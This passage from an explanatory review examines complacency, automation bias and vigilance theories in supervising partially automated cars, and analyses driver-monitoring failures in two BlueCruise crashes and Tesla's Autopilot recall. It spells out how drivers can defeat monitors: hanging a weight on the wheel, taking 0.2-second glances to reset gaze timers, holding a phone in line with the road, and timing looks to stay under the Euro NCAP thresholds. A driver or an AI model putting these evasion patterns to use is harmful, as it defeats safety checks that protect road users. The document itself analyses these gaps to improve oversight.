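This is lowest when *T* is 10 seconds. If problems become 100 times rarer, the second term shrinks to *T*/10,000 and the best interval rises to 100 seconds. The operator now takes 50 seconds on average to notice a problem instead of 5. They are still looking exactly as often as they should, and the total damage from delays has fallen by nine-tenths, but an investigator might see the slower response as complacency.

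The same reasoning is less reassuring in a car, where a delay of a few seconds can turn a near miss into a crash. If a driver has to notice a failure within three seconds, looking up briefly every six seconds will catch about half of the failures in time, and looking up every 30 seconds will catch about a tenth. The driver also decides how often looking up is worth the effort, but other people share the risk, and the rate that suits the driver may be far too low to protect a pedestrian.

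Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson applied Moray and Inagaki's test to data from simulations like the one in 1993. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they calculated how efficient participants' looking patterns were. In their model, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, unlike in the plant example. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

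This weakens the usual reading of the 1993 result but doesn't overturn it, because the participants still missed failures that others caught. Whether someone counts as complacent also depends on the penalties the researcher assigns to looking and to delays, and there is no agreed set of penalties for real driving.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and questioned the concept of automation-induced complacency itself. It was their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that is mistaken for a scientific explanation.

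Critics of the term "complacency" object that it replaces one label with another. A scientific explanation would break a large idea into smaller parts that researchers can measure. Saying that a pilot missed a warning through complacency, and then describing complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, doesn't explain why the pilot missed it.

They also argue that nobody can prove such a claim false, because whenever a supervisor misses a failure, an investigator can call them complacent. Lastly, people apply the idea to situations it was never meant to cover.

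The accident reports that Aerossurance collects illustrate this last point. They use the word "complacency" for a pilot who doubled his rate of climb at the cabin crew's request, a miscalculated take-off, and a parachuting organisation's attitude to safety. British rail investigators found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in accidents and near misses involving track workers. In one 2015 case, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done so safely before lunch. None of these people was monitoring an automated system. One well-known scheme for classifying accident causes lists complacency without defining it.

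In a 2012 paper described by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. This distinction is useful because the two cases call for different remedies. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed relying less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance, which an observer can record.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 by pointing to many experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily responses and questionnaires, supplemented by computer models. They also insisted that these states are distinct from performance. A driver who doesn't know what is behind the car may finish the trip safely because nothing happens, but their situation awareness is still poor. If a state can vary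 separately from the outcome, researchers can test predictions about it and find them false.

That is a good answer for trust, because experimenters can raise or lower trust before a failure and then compare it with what people do. It is less complete for complacency, which was not one of the three ideas the answer was meant to defend. Calling someone complacent means judging that they did less than they should have. Researchers can test that judgement only if they state in advance how often the person should look and then record how often the person did.

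### Automation bias

Complacency means checking too rarely. Automation bias, a related problem with machines that give advice, means relying on a recommendation, or on the lack of a warning, despite other available evidence to the contrary. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which the machine gives no warning and the person does nothing, from errors of commission, in which the person follows a wrong recommendation.

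In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students in a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed a response. When the aid did not report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, even though the gauges contradicted it. Doctors who use computer aids can make similar errors.

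Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two problems together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which describes them as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role. In their account, a reliable system, a heavy load of other tasks and a trusting attitude each make a person more likely to turn attention away from the automation or from evidence that it is wrong. If nothing goes wrong, the person learns that checking was unnecessary and checks even less, until they notice a failure and start to check more.

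This cycle explains why over-reliance can grow for months without anyone choosing it. It also explains why some people look at the right gauge and still follow bad advice. They look without properly taking in the information, which Parasuraman and Manzey also count as a failure of attention.

Dekker rejected the account in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He repeated John Flach's warning that such models are circular, because investigators attribute an operator's loss of situation awareness to complacency and infer the complacency from that same loss. Joost de Winter had suggested that researchers could keep using such concepts if they treated them as operational, meaning defined by how people measure them. Dekker replied that in practice people take the concepts to describe something real.

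Eye tracking offers one way to avoid the circular reasoning. Researchers can record who looks at a gauge too rarely before any failure occurs, then predict who will miss the failure, and that prediction can be wrong. Avoiding the circularity is harder when a person looked at the gauge and still missed the failure. A theory that attributes both kinds of miss to attention could explain every missed failure, unless researchers find separate evidence that the person did not take in what they saw.

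### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people learn to leave things to the machine, they should cope worse with its failures when it does more of the work. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when the machine chooses and carries out actions as well as gathering and analysing information, or when it does more of the work at any stage.

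A higher degree of automation improved performance in routine operation and, less clearly, reduced workload. It was also associated with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Harm was most likely when systems moved from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. A Level 2 car is well past that point because it both chooses how to steer and turns the wheel.

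The meta-analysis supports the idea that handing over more of a task makes failures harder to manage, but it doesn't test whether rarer failures are harder to catch. Degree of automation is separate from reliability, since a system that controls everything can still fail often and one that only displays information can be almost perfect.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on how people work with automation, likewise associates higher levels of automation with a greater chance that people miss system failures. But reliable automation does not always make people passive. In a laboratory experiment described in the review, people working with automation far more capable than they were felt that they were contributing too little and intervened more often than necessary.

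Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged this idea more directly by studying licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off between benefits in routine work and drawbacks elsewhere as the degree of automation increased, and they questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when automation fails. A proper test with professional crews is expensive. Only the first failure is a complete surprise, so each crew can provide just one measurement of how people respond after learning to rely on a machine.

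## Is the supervisor underloaded or overloaded?

The underload and overload views call for opposite remedies. If supervisors miss failures because they have too little to do, designers should give them more. If watching exhausts them, extra work will make them miss more, and designers should simplify or shorten the watch. Both views can explain why people detect fewer signals over time, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the task and measure how the decline changes.

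### What each view predicts

| Change or measurement | Underload view | Overload view |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring becomes harder | Detection declines more slowly, because the task holds attention | Detection declines faster, because resources run out sooner |
| The person gets a light second task | Detection improves | Detection gets worse or stays the same |
| The person takes a break | Variety restores performance | Rest restores performance |
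| The person rates the workload | Low | High |

Underload theorists expect extra work to help only when the original task was too easy, so a result counts against their theory only if that task was undemanding. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* describes how researchers can test the underload and overload views by varying the number of tasks a person does at once. The results so far are mixed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an experiment in which detection declined markedly under both low and high load but held steady at an intermediate load. Other researchers have not always been able to reproduce this.

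Almost any break gives people both variety and rest, so studies of breaks can't easily show whether supervisors are underloaded or overloaded. Mackworth found that a telephone call could restore his participants' performance, as a half-hour break did. A call is hardly a rest, which favours the underload view, but it may use different mental resources from watching a clock, so the resources used for watching could recover during the call.

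### Making the monitoring harder

The most direct test with drivers is a 60-person simulator study that Rice University announced in 2019. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton varied how demanding the monitoring was.

The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight road in fog. As in the 2018 experiment, participants watched for hazards, which were stopped vehicles sticking out into their lane. Each stopped vehicle was visible for about a third of a second, and about one in 19 was a hazard. Half the participants passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and the other half every four seconds. Within each half, some knew that the vehicles would alternate between the left and right sides of the road, while for others the side was random. Each of the four groups had 15 drivers.

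Drivers detected more hazards when the vehicles came at the slower rate and when they knew where to look. Across all conditions, detection declined over the 40 minutes, mainly between the first ten minutes and the second. Drivers became less sensitive to hazards and more reluctant to respond. The practice drive had contained nearly twice the share of dangerous vehicles, which could explain the reluctance but not the loss of sensitivity. Drivers rated the workload as high and became more distressed. Greenlee and his co-authors concluded that overload probably causes the decline.

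The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. People would probably detect fewer hazards at the faster rate even if they never got tired, because they had less time to prepare for each one. The overload view differs in predicting that detection declines more steeply when the task is harder. Detection fell about three times as much in the hardest condition as in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 drivers in each condition, the study may have been too small to establish a difference.

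The workload ratings are also puzzling. Some drivers had to inspect twice as many vehicles as others, yet the ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. Greenlee and his co-authors suggest that the questionnaires were not sensitive enough, or that drivers do not notice when monitoring becomes more demanding. Either way, a high rating is a poor measure of how quickly a person is using up mental resources.

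Even the easiest condition required a judgement every four seconds, so the study cannot show what would happen on an empty motorway, where underload is most likely. It does give designers good reason not to add visual work when a driver is already busy.

### Mindlessness or effort?

Laboratory psychologists have similarly disagreed about whether people miss signals because they have stopped trying or because the effort has tired them out. In *Oops!*, Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) argued that repetition lets people slip into automatic behaviour, such as pouring cream into the coffee of a guest who wanted it black.

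Their test reverses the usual vigilance task. A person sees 225 digits in 4.3 minutes and presses a key for every digit except 3, which appears 25 times. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so the person has to keep paying attention to avoid pressing when a 3 appears. Healthy volunteers who made more errors also tended to have more everyday lapses, according to both their own reports and those of people who knew them. The correlations were modest, at just under 0.3. A more conventional test, in which people responded only to rare targets, showed no significant correlation with everyday lapses.

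Robertson and his co-authors also found that people sped up just before an error, which suggests that they had begun pressing without checking each digit. However, someone pressing quickly may notice the 3 and still be unable to stop in time, and the researchers acknowledged that a failure to stop is hard to separate from a failure to attend. The test also differs from supervising a car, where the person does nothing for long periods and has to start acting when something goes wrong.

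*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) compared the two kinds of task. Sixty-four students spent 50 minutes inspecting images of factory parts, of which one in 20 was damaged. Half had to press a key for each damaged part. The others had to press it for each good part instead, which should have encouraged mindless pressing.

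The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, both far higher than those of people who did a simple card-sorting task. If mindlessness means withdrawing effort, the second version should have felt less demanding. Detection declined in both versions, but more steeply in the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what one would expect if habitual pressing caused the lapses.

These results count against the idea that observers stop trying, but they don't rule out a less extreme version of it. Only 16 people in each group rated their workload, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Both groups also reported feeling less engaged than the card sorters, as the mindlessness account would predict.

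A simple task can still take a lot of effort. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* attributes the difficulty of vigilance tasks mainly to keeping one's attention on something monotonous, since the tasks themselves are usually simple. A supervisor could therefore have too little to do and still find the job exhausting, because they have to keep bringing their attention back to it.

In *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance* (2008), 176 people watched for signals that were either easy or hard to see. The visibility of the signals affected both how well people performed overall and how quickly their performance declined, but their reports of unrelated thoughts did not follow the same pattern. This counts against the theory that wandering thoughts cause the decline, although participants reported their thoughts only after the task and may not have remembered them accurately.

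### Resource-control theory

In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), Thomson, Besner and Smilek argue that neither mind-wandering nor depletion alone explains all the findings, and they propose a theory that combines parts of both views.

Their resource-control theory assumes that a person's attentional capacity stays constant during a task. The mind wanders by default, and wandering thoughts use some of that capacity. To keep enough attention on the task, a person needs executive control, the ability to hold a goal in mind and resist distractions. This control weakens over time, so thoughts unrelated to the task take up a growing share of attention.

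Suppose a driver always has 100 units of attention. At first, 80 go to the road and 20 to thoughts about work. After half an hour, the split is 50 to 50. The 50 units left for the road are enough for a driving task that needs 40, but not for one that needs 60. The theory can therefore explain why performance declines sooner on harder tasks, without assuming that total attention has fallen.

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested the theory with data from 617 people. For 33 minutes, participants reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it. They also had to notice when the central arrow was out of position, and quickly stop a counter whenever one appeared. As time went on, participants detected fewer displaced arrows and the surrounding arrows interfered more, which indicates that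 executive control was weakening.

People whose control weakened showed a larger drop in detection, as the theory predicts. But the correlation between the two declines was only 0.14 in magnitude, so one accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. Detection also fell among people whose control did not weaken. The results for the counter were inconsistent, and in this dataset people who kept their control slowed down more.

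The weakness may come partly from the researchers' unreliable estimate of how much each person's executive control changed. They also had no measure of mind-wandering, and their data could not show that losing control causes people to miss signals. Luna and his co-authors cite an earlier experiment by Satterfield and colleagues that tested causation by tiring people's executive control before a vigilance task, which made no difference to how they performed over time. Resource-control theory may describe part of the decline, but the evidence so far suggests that something else accounts for most of it.

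### The cost of missing something better

Motivation is one possible explanation for the decline. Opportunity-cost accounts also assume that capacity is constant, but they explain the decline as a choice, usually an unconscious one. A person who keeps watching a display gives up the chance to do something more rewarding. As the watch continues without result, the value of the alternatives begins to outweigh the benefit of watching, and attention moves elsewhere. The person feels this lost value as effort.

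This would explain why people describe dull tasks as hard work. It also suggests that a phone on the passenger seat makes supervising a car more tiring, even if the driver never picks it up, because the driver then has something better to do.

If the decline is partly a choice, rewards should reduce it. Luna and colleagues cite a study by Reteig and colleagues in which people who had worked for an hour were unexpectedly offered money, and their performance recovered, but only partly. In another study, Esterman and colleagues reduced the decline by warning people that an error could cost them a large sum. An offer of money should not refill a fixed store of attention that has run out.

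A depletion theorist can reply that people keep some resources in reserve and use them when the stakes rise. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a biological version: the brain stores a small amount of fuel as glycogen and might use it only when continuing seems worthwhile. This would combine depletion with a weighing of costs and benefits, but researchers have not yet shown that glycogen plays this role. Without such evidence, the depletion theory is very hard to disprove, because a hidden reserve lets it explain both a decline in performance and a recovery.

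Peter Hancock goes further and calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argues that experimenters produce the decline by making people watch something they have no reason to care about. This objection is broader than his complaint about dull laboratory displays, because a more realistic display would not give people a reason to watch it. Some evidence supports him. People do better when they control the pace of a vigilance task, and one study of people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal, found no loss of sensitivity over time.

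Greenlee and his colleagues reply that performance declined in their driving simulator, which showed a realistic moving scene. Performance had remained stable in an earlier experiment by Szalma and colleagues that also used a moving scene. The driving result shows that realism alone does not prevent a decline, but it does not affect the rest of Hancock's argument. The participants in the driving study were students earning course credit, who had handed over their phones and watches, did not know how long the drive would last, and could not be hurt if they missed a hazard.

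Hancock's explanation should be less relevant to real roads, because a Level 2 driver has a strong reason to avoid a crash. But somebody else designed the job of supervising the car, and the driver may do it for hundreds of hours without ever seeing a benefit.

### Giving drivers something to do

If underload is the problem, a little activity should help. Most trials of this idea have involved Level 3 cars, whose drivers can become too sleepy to take over.

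In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, Cockram, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a talking assistant in a real automated car on a closed track. Forty people first watched videos while the car drove, then sat through repeated three-minute laps with nothing to do. Near the end, the assistant, which was called Zoe and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, talked to 25 of them for two minutes. It asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 continued in silence.

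Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before and after the conversation. Ratings fell in the group that talked to Zoe, and afterwards that group was significantly less sleepy than the other group. Fidgeting also decreased, though some people kept yawning and blinking slowly.

This shows that drivers felt more alert, but not that they would have detected more hazards. All drivers received a takeover request on the last lap, but the researchers did not analyse how well they responded. The researchers collected the second rating about a minute after the conversation ended, so the study does not show how long the effect lasted. Participants knew the study was about a conversational assistant and gave their ratings aloud to the safety driver beside them, which may have encouraged them to report a benefit.

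Cockram and colleagues describe earlier trials with similar results. Bier and colleagues found that both trivia questions and a human co-driver delayed fatigue in a simulator. Huang and colleagues found more arousal in drivers' electrical brain activity when they talked to an assistant. The best evidence of improved performance comes from Mahajan and colleagues, whose simulated assistant spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute drive. Drivers were less sleepy, and in a follow-up they were 39 percent more likely to take over successfully.

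Mahajan's assistant also gave hazard alerts, so the improvement may have come partly from the alerts rather than the conversation. Taking over successfully when asked is also different from noticing a failure without being asked, which a Level 2 driver has to do. Conversation could even make failures harder to notice, since the drivers in Strayer's phone experiment took in less of what they looked at.

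### Frequent signals and rare failures

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from tasks in which signals are far more common than failures on the road. Grier's participants saw 50 damaged parts in 50 minutes. If a car failed once every 10,000 miles, someone driving 12,000 miles a year would take more than 40 years to see 50 failures.

Frequent signals also remind people what to look for and give them a reason to keep looking. In Greenlee's simulator, participants had to judge every stopped vehicle, and such repeated decisions could use up mental resources. A driver on a motorway can stop making these decisions, and the car will usually carry on safely. The overload view may therefore describe supervisors who keep checking, and the underload view those who have stopped. The same driver could keep checking at the start of a trip and have stopped an hour later.

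Testing people in real cars does not remove this difficulty. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, used a detection task to measure drivers' vigilance in four partially automated cars, including a Tesla Model 3. Such a task can track alertness on a real road, but it adds frequent signals to a job in which failures are rare. It also gives the driver more to do, which on the underload view could reduce the problem the researchers are trying to measure.

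### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would vary the workload before a failure while keeping the failure the same. Researchers could recruit people who have used a Level 2 car for months and have them supervise one on a quiet test track for 40 minutes. The car would then drift slowly out of its lane without warning. Each person would experience only one failure, because they would then be watching for another.

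There would be four groups:

- One would only monitor the car.
- Another would also do a light task that kept their eyes on the road, such as reading speed-limit signs aloud.
- A third would have regular rests with nothing to do, while a safety driver took responsibility.
- The last would only monitor, but would earn a large payment for catching any failure.

Half of each group would face the failure after five minutes instead of 40. Comparing the two halves would show how much performance had declined and whether the light task interfered from the start.

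If overload causes the decline, the group with rests should do best at 40 minutes, and the group with the extra task should do worst. If underload causes it, the extra task should help and empty rests should not. If the decline is mainly due to motivation, the paid group should do almost as well at 40 minutes as at five.

The experiment would need far more drivers than the 106 in the Volvo experiments. If 30 percent of one group missed the failure and 15 percent of another did, researchers would need about 120 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With each of the four groups split in two, that comes to nearly 1,000 drivers. Comparing the size of the decline between groups would take even more. If the drivers who only monitored missed as many failures at five minutes as at 40, underload or overload that built up during the drive could not explain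 their misses. Researchers would then have to look at what the drivers expected from the car before the drive began.

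## Can warnings, cameras and training keep a driver attentive?

Carmakers mostly deal with inattentive drivers through driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to infer whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings if not. The systems check the driver's hands or eyes. No sensor in a production car measures attention itself, and a driver can have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road while thinking about something else.

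### What a car can infer from hands and eyes

The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering system to measure how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. Hands resting on a wheel usually make small movements that the sensor can detect, and if it detects none for a while, the car issues a warning. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* describes the sequence in the regulation that applied to Level 2 cars in Europe. A visual warning appears after 15 seconds, a sound or vibration joins it after another 15, and the automation switches off after 30 more. At 70 mph, a driver could therefore travel about 1.9 kilometres with their hands off the wheel before the automation switches off, ignoring warnings for the last 45 seconds of that minute.

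Steering-wheel torque is weak evidence of attention. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other, or hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. A driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel lightly may get a needless warning. Holding the wheel may not make a driver safer, either. In the Volvo experiments, Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers told to hold the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as the others.

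The newer method films the driver's face with a camera. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and matches this to an area of the car, such as the windshield, the central screen or a side window. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A camera that tracks only the head will miss a lizard glance down at a phone. Dark sunglasses, a hat or a hand on top of the wheel can also block the camera's view, and Euro NCAP expects the car to alert the driver within ten seconds when this happens.

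Gaze is better evidence of attention than steering torque, but a driver can look at the road without taking it in. In the later Volvo experiments, a gaze camera would have rated almost every driver as attentive just before the obstacle, whether or not they went on to crash.

### The San Antonio crash

Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, shows how camera-based driver monitoring can fail. In its hands-free mode for mapped highways, the car checks only the driver's gaze. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved this mode. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car warned drivers after they looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If they kept looking away, the warnings became more urgent and the car eventually braked. But looking at the road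 for just 0.2 seconds could restart the five-second timer.

On the night of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E through San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane. Its driver was severely drunk, but investigators could not establish why the car had stopped. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

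The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second in those five seconds. Each look restarted the warning timer, so the car gave no warning, and its software classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The car had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact, each time after a long look away.

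In principle, a driver could satisfy this timer indefinitely while watching the road 4 percent of the time, by alternating 4.8 seconds of looking away with 0.2-second glances at the road.

A 0.4-second look is probably too short for a driver to recognise an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people recognised dangerous road scenes from clips of less than half a second, but half of those scenes contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put a hazard in only 1 percent of the scenes, people missed 57 percent of the hazards. The San Antonio driver was on a quiet highway, where a stationary car was much less likely than that. He also had to recognise that the Honda was stationary, which at night he could judge mainly from how quickly its image grew.

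An attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight and lit, and at the Ford's speed the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda late but changed lanes and avoided it.

### What the European rule would have changed

Euro NCAP awards points to cars that detect repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones. Its protocol defines a long distraction as a single look away of three to four seconds, and a short distraction as a series of glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. According to the NTSB, the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets each carmaker set the length of this look, so some cars may reset the count after a shorter one.

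With a two-second reset, none of the driver's last three looks at the road would have cleared his count. Whether the count would have reached ten seconds by the time of the crash depends on what he did earlier, which the NTSB describes only in part. The warning 8 seconds before impact could have followed a look away of either 5 or 8 seconds, depending on where he was looking. The NTSB also doesn't say where he looked between 8 and 5 seconds before impact. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the count started from zero with the look away that set off that warning.

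| Look away before the last warning | What he did next | Count reaches 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Looked at the road for 2 s or more | Not before impact |
| 5 s | Looked at the road for 0.4 s, then away again | 2.2 s before impact |
| 8 s | Looked at the road for 0.4 s, then away again | 5.6 s before impact |

A warning 2.2 seconds before impact would have come when the Honda was about 73 metres away. This would probably have been too late, because the average takeover time in the cases that Liang and colleagues cite is 2.72 seconds. A warning 5.6 seconds before impact would have come at about 187 metres. A driver who took the average time to respond would then have had about 96 metres left, enough to stop with hard braking on a dry road.

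The limit on single looks might also have helped, because it would have brought his last warning forward by at least a second or two. But he had already had two warnings within half a minute and had gone back to the screen both times. The European rule would have identified him as distracted when Ford's did not, but it would probably have given him only one more warning of the same kind.

The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That total includes the whole look that led to the first warning, but most of that look came before the 30 seconds began. The recorded warnings and glances show that he looked away for 10 to 13 of those 30 seconds, although he may have looked away at other moments too.

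The European rule also permits a lot of inattention. A driver could look at a screen four times for about 2.5 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and then watch the road for two full seconds. The count of seconds spent looking away would stop just short of ten and reset. By repeating this, the driver could look away for nearly 80 percent of the trip without a warning. Euro NCAP also lets some carmakers stop issuing distraction warnings for the rest of a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one, though those cars must still adjust their crash-avoidance systems when the driver looks away.

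### The Philadelphia crash

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, in a work zone on a Philadelphia highway. A car had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman using hands-free BlueCruise hit the rear car at 72 mph, where the speed limit was 45 mph. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol at the time was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken.

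The camera system recorded the driver as looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the only photograph it saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators thought it was probably a phone, but they could not examine her phone. Its call records show no call or text at that moment, so she may have been using an app.

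Investigators tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. They put a test driver in the same model of car and matched her posture. He held a phone upright and then sideways above the wheel and looked straight at it. The system consistently recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield". Its camera sat on top of the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see an object between the wheel and the windshield. The test shows that she could have read a phone in that position without getting a warning, but not that she did.

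Better phone detection might not have saved anyone, because the driver would still have been impaired and BlueCruise's camera system is not designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness. Speeding also gave her less time to react. The stationary car was in view for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, but would have been in view for nearly 8 seconds at the speed limit. Another car swerved out of the way shortly before the crash and may have blocked her view for part of that time.

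Euro NCAP's current phone tests might not cover a phone held directly in line with the road. They include a phone held towards either side of the wheel or in front of the windscreen, but the windscreen test leaves out the central part of the driver's view. Looking at a phone there is the hardest to distinguish from looking at the road by gaze alone, because the eyes point the same way.

The NTSB concluded that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. This is reasonable for the San Antonio driver, who had driven nearly 12,000 miles in his car and understood the system. The evidence is weaker for the Philadelphia driver, because alcohol could explain much of her behaviour and investigators could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

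The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026), which can recommend changes but not impose them, asked the federal road safety regulator to require systems that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. It made a similar request to Ford.

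### How drivers behave over weeks of use

Researchers have put cameras in cars and recorded ordinary drivers for weeks to see how people normally use these systems, which two crashes cannot show. The NTSB summarises several such studies, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and others. Drivers used phones and screens more in Level 2 mode than when driving manually, and their average and longest looks away from the road were longer.

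These recordings are a useful check on surveys. The Level 2 drivers who answered Nordhoff and colleagues' questionnaire said texting was among the things they did least, but drivers may not notice how often they pick up a phone, or may not want to admit it. Recordings may not show typical behaviour either, because people may behave better than usual when they know they are being filmed.

Drivers can become less attentive as they get used to a system. In an IIHS study published in 2021, Reagan and colleagues followed volunteers who drove a Volvo with lane centring for about a month. By the end, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Reagan and colleagues later compared two generations of one carmaker's system. The newer one could steer for longer without interruption, and its drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving, as the over-reliance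 explanation predicts. A warning system tuned for one version of a car may therefore be too lenient for the next.

Drivers also adapt to the warnings themselves. In an IIHS study of Tesla's Autopilot by Mueller and colleagues, drivers received a first warning to put their hands on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about 19 times an hour at 60 mph. They usually responded within a few seconds, and over the month the warnings escalated to a more urgent stage much less often. But the drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things, because they had learned how the warnings worked and how little they had to do to stop them. The drop in escalations therefore didn't show that they were paying more attention.

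Railways have had a similar problem for decades. Many train cabs have a device that applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or pedal at intervals or when a warning sounds. Rail researchers have found that drivers can learn to press it automatically, sometimes while drowsy. Nudging a car's steering wheel in response to a prompt can become the same kind of habit. The nudge shows that the driver can still respond, but not that they know what is happening ahead.

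It is harder to satisfy a gaze camera without looking up, and the camera may also need to give fewer warnings. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols Prevalence of Distraction in Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that drivers on real roads met Euro NCAP's definition of a long distraction once every 1.1 hours and of a short one once every 4.8 hours. That would mean about one warning an hour, compared with 19 in the Tesla study. However, Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring systems, and its figures describe driving in general. Drivers using Level 2 automation look away for longer, so they would probably get more warnings.

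### Tesla's recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to make drivers using Autopilot more attentive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, had found that Autopilot's checks on the driver might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update made visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering feature away from major highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to respond.

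In April 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. The agency had identified at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Those 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but even a very effective remedy would leave some crashes in a fleet of two million cars. To tell whether the update reduced the problem, the regulator would need to know how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how many similar crashes would have happened over the same distance without the update.

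Crashes involving Autopilot are hard to count because a report that it was on may be wrong. In its original investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It excluded all but 467, for reasons such as too little information, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot having been off. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.

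The NTSB explains that carmakers must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. This is sensible, because a driver may take over a moment too late, but it means that the count of reported crashes may include some that happened after the system switched off. The evidence is firmer where investigators have recovered data from the car. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB established that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

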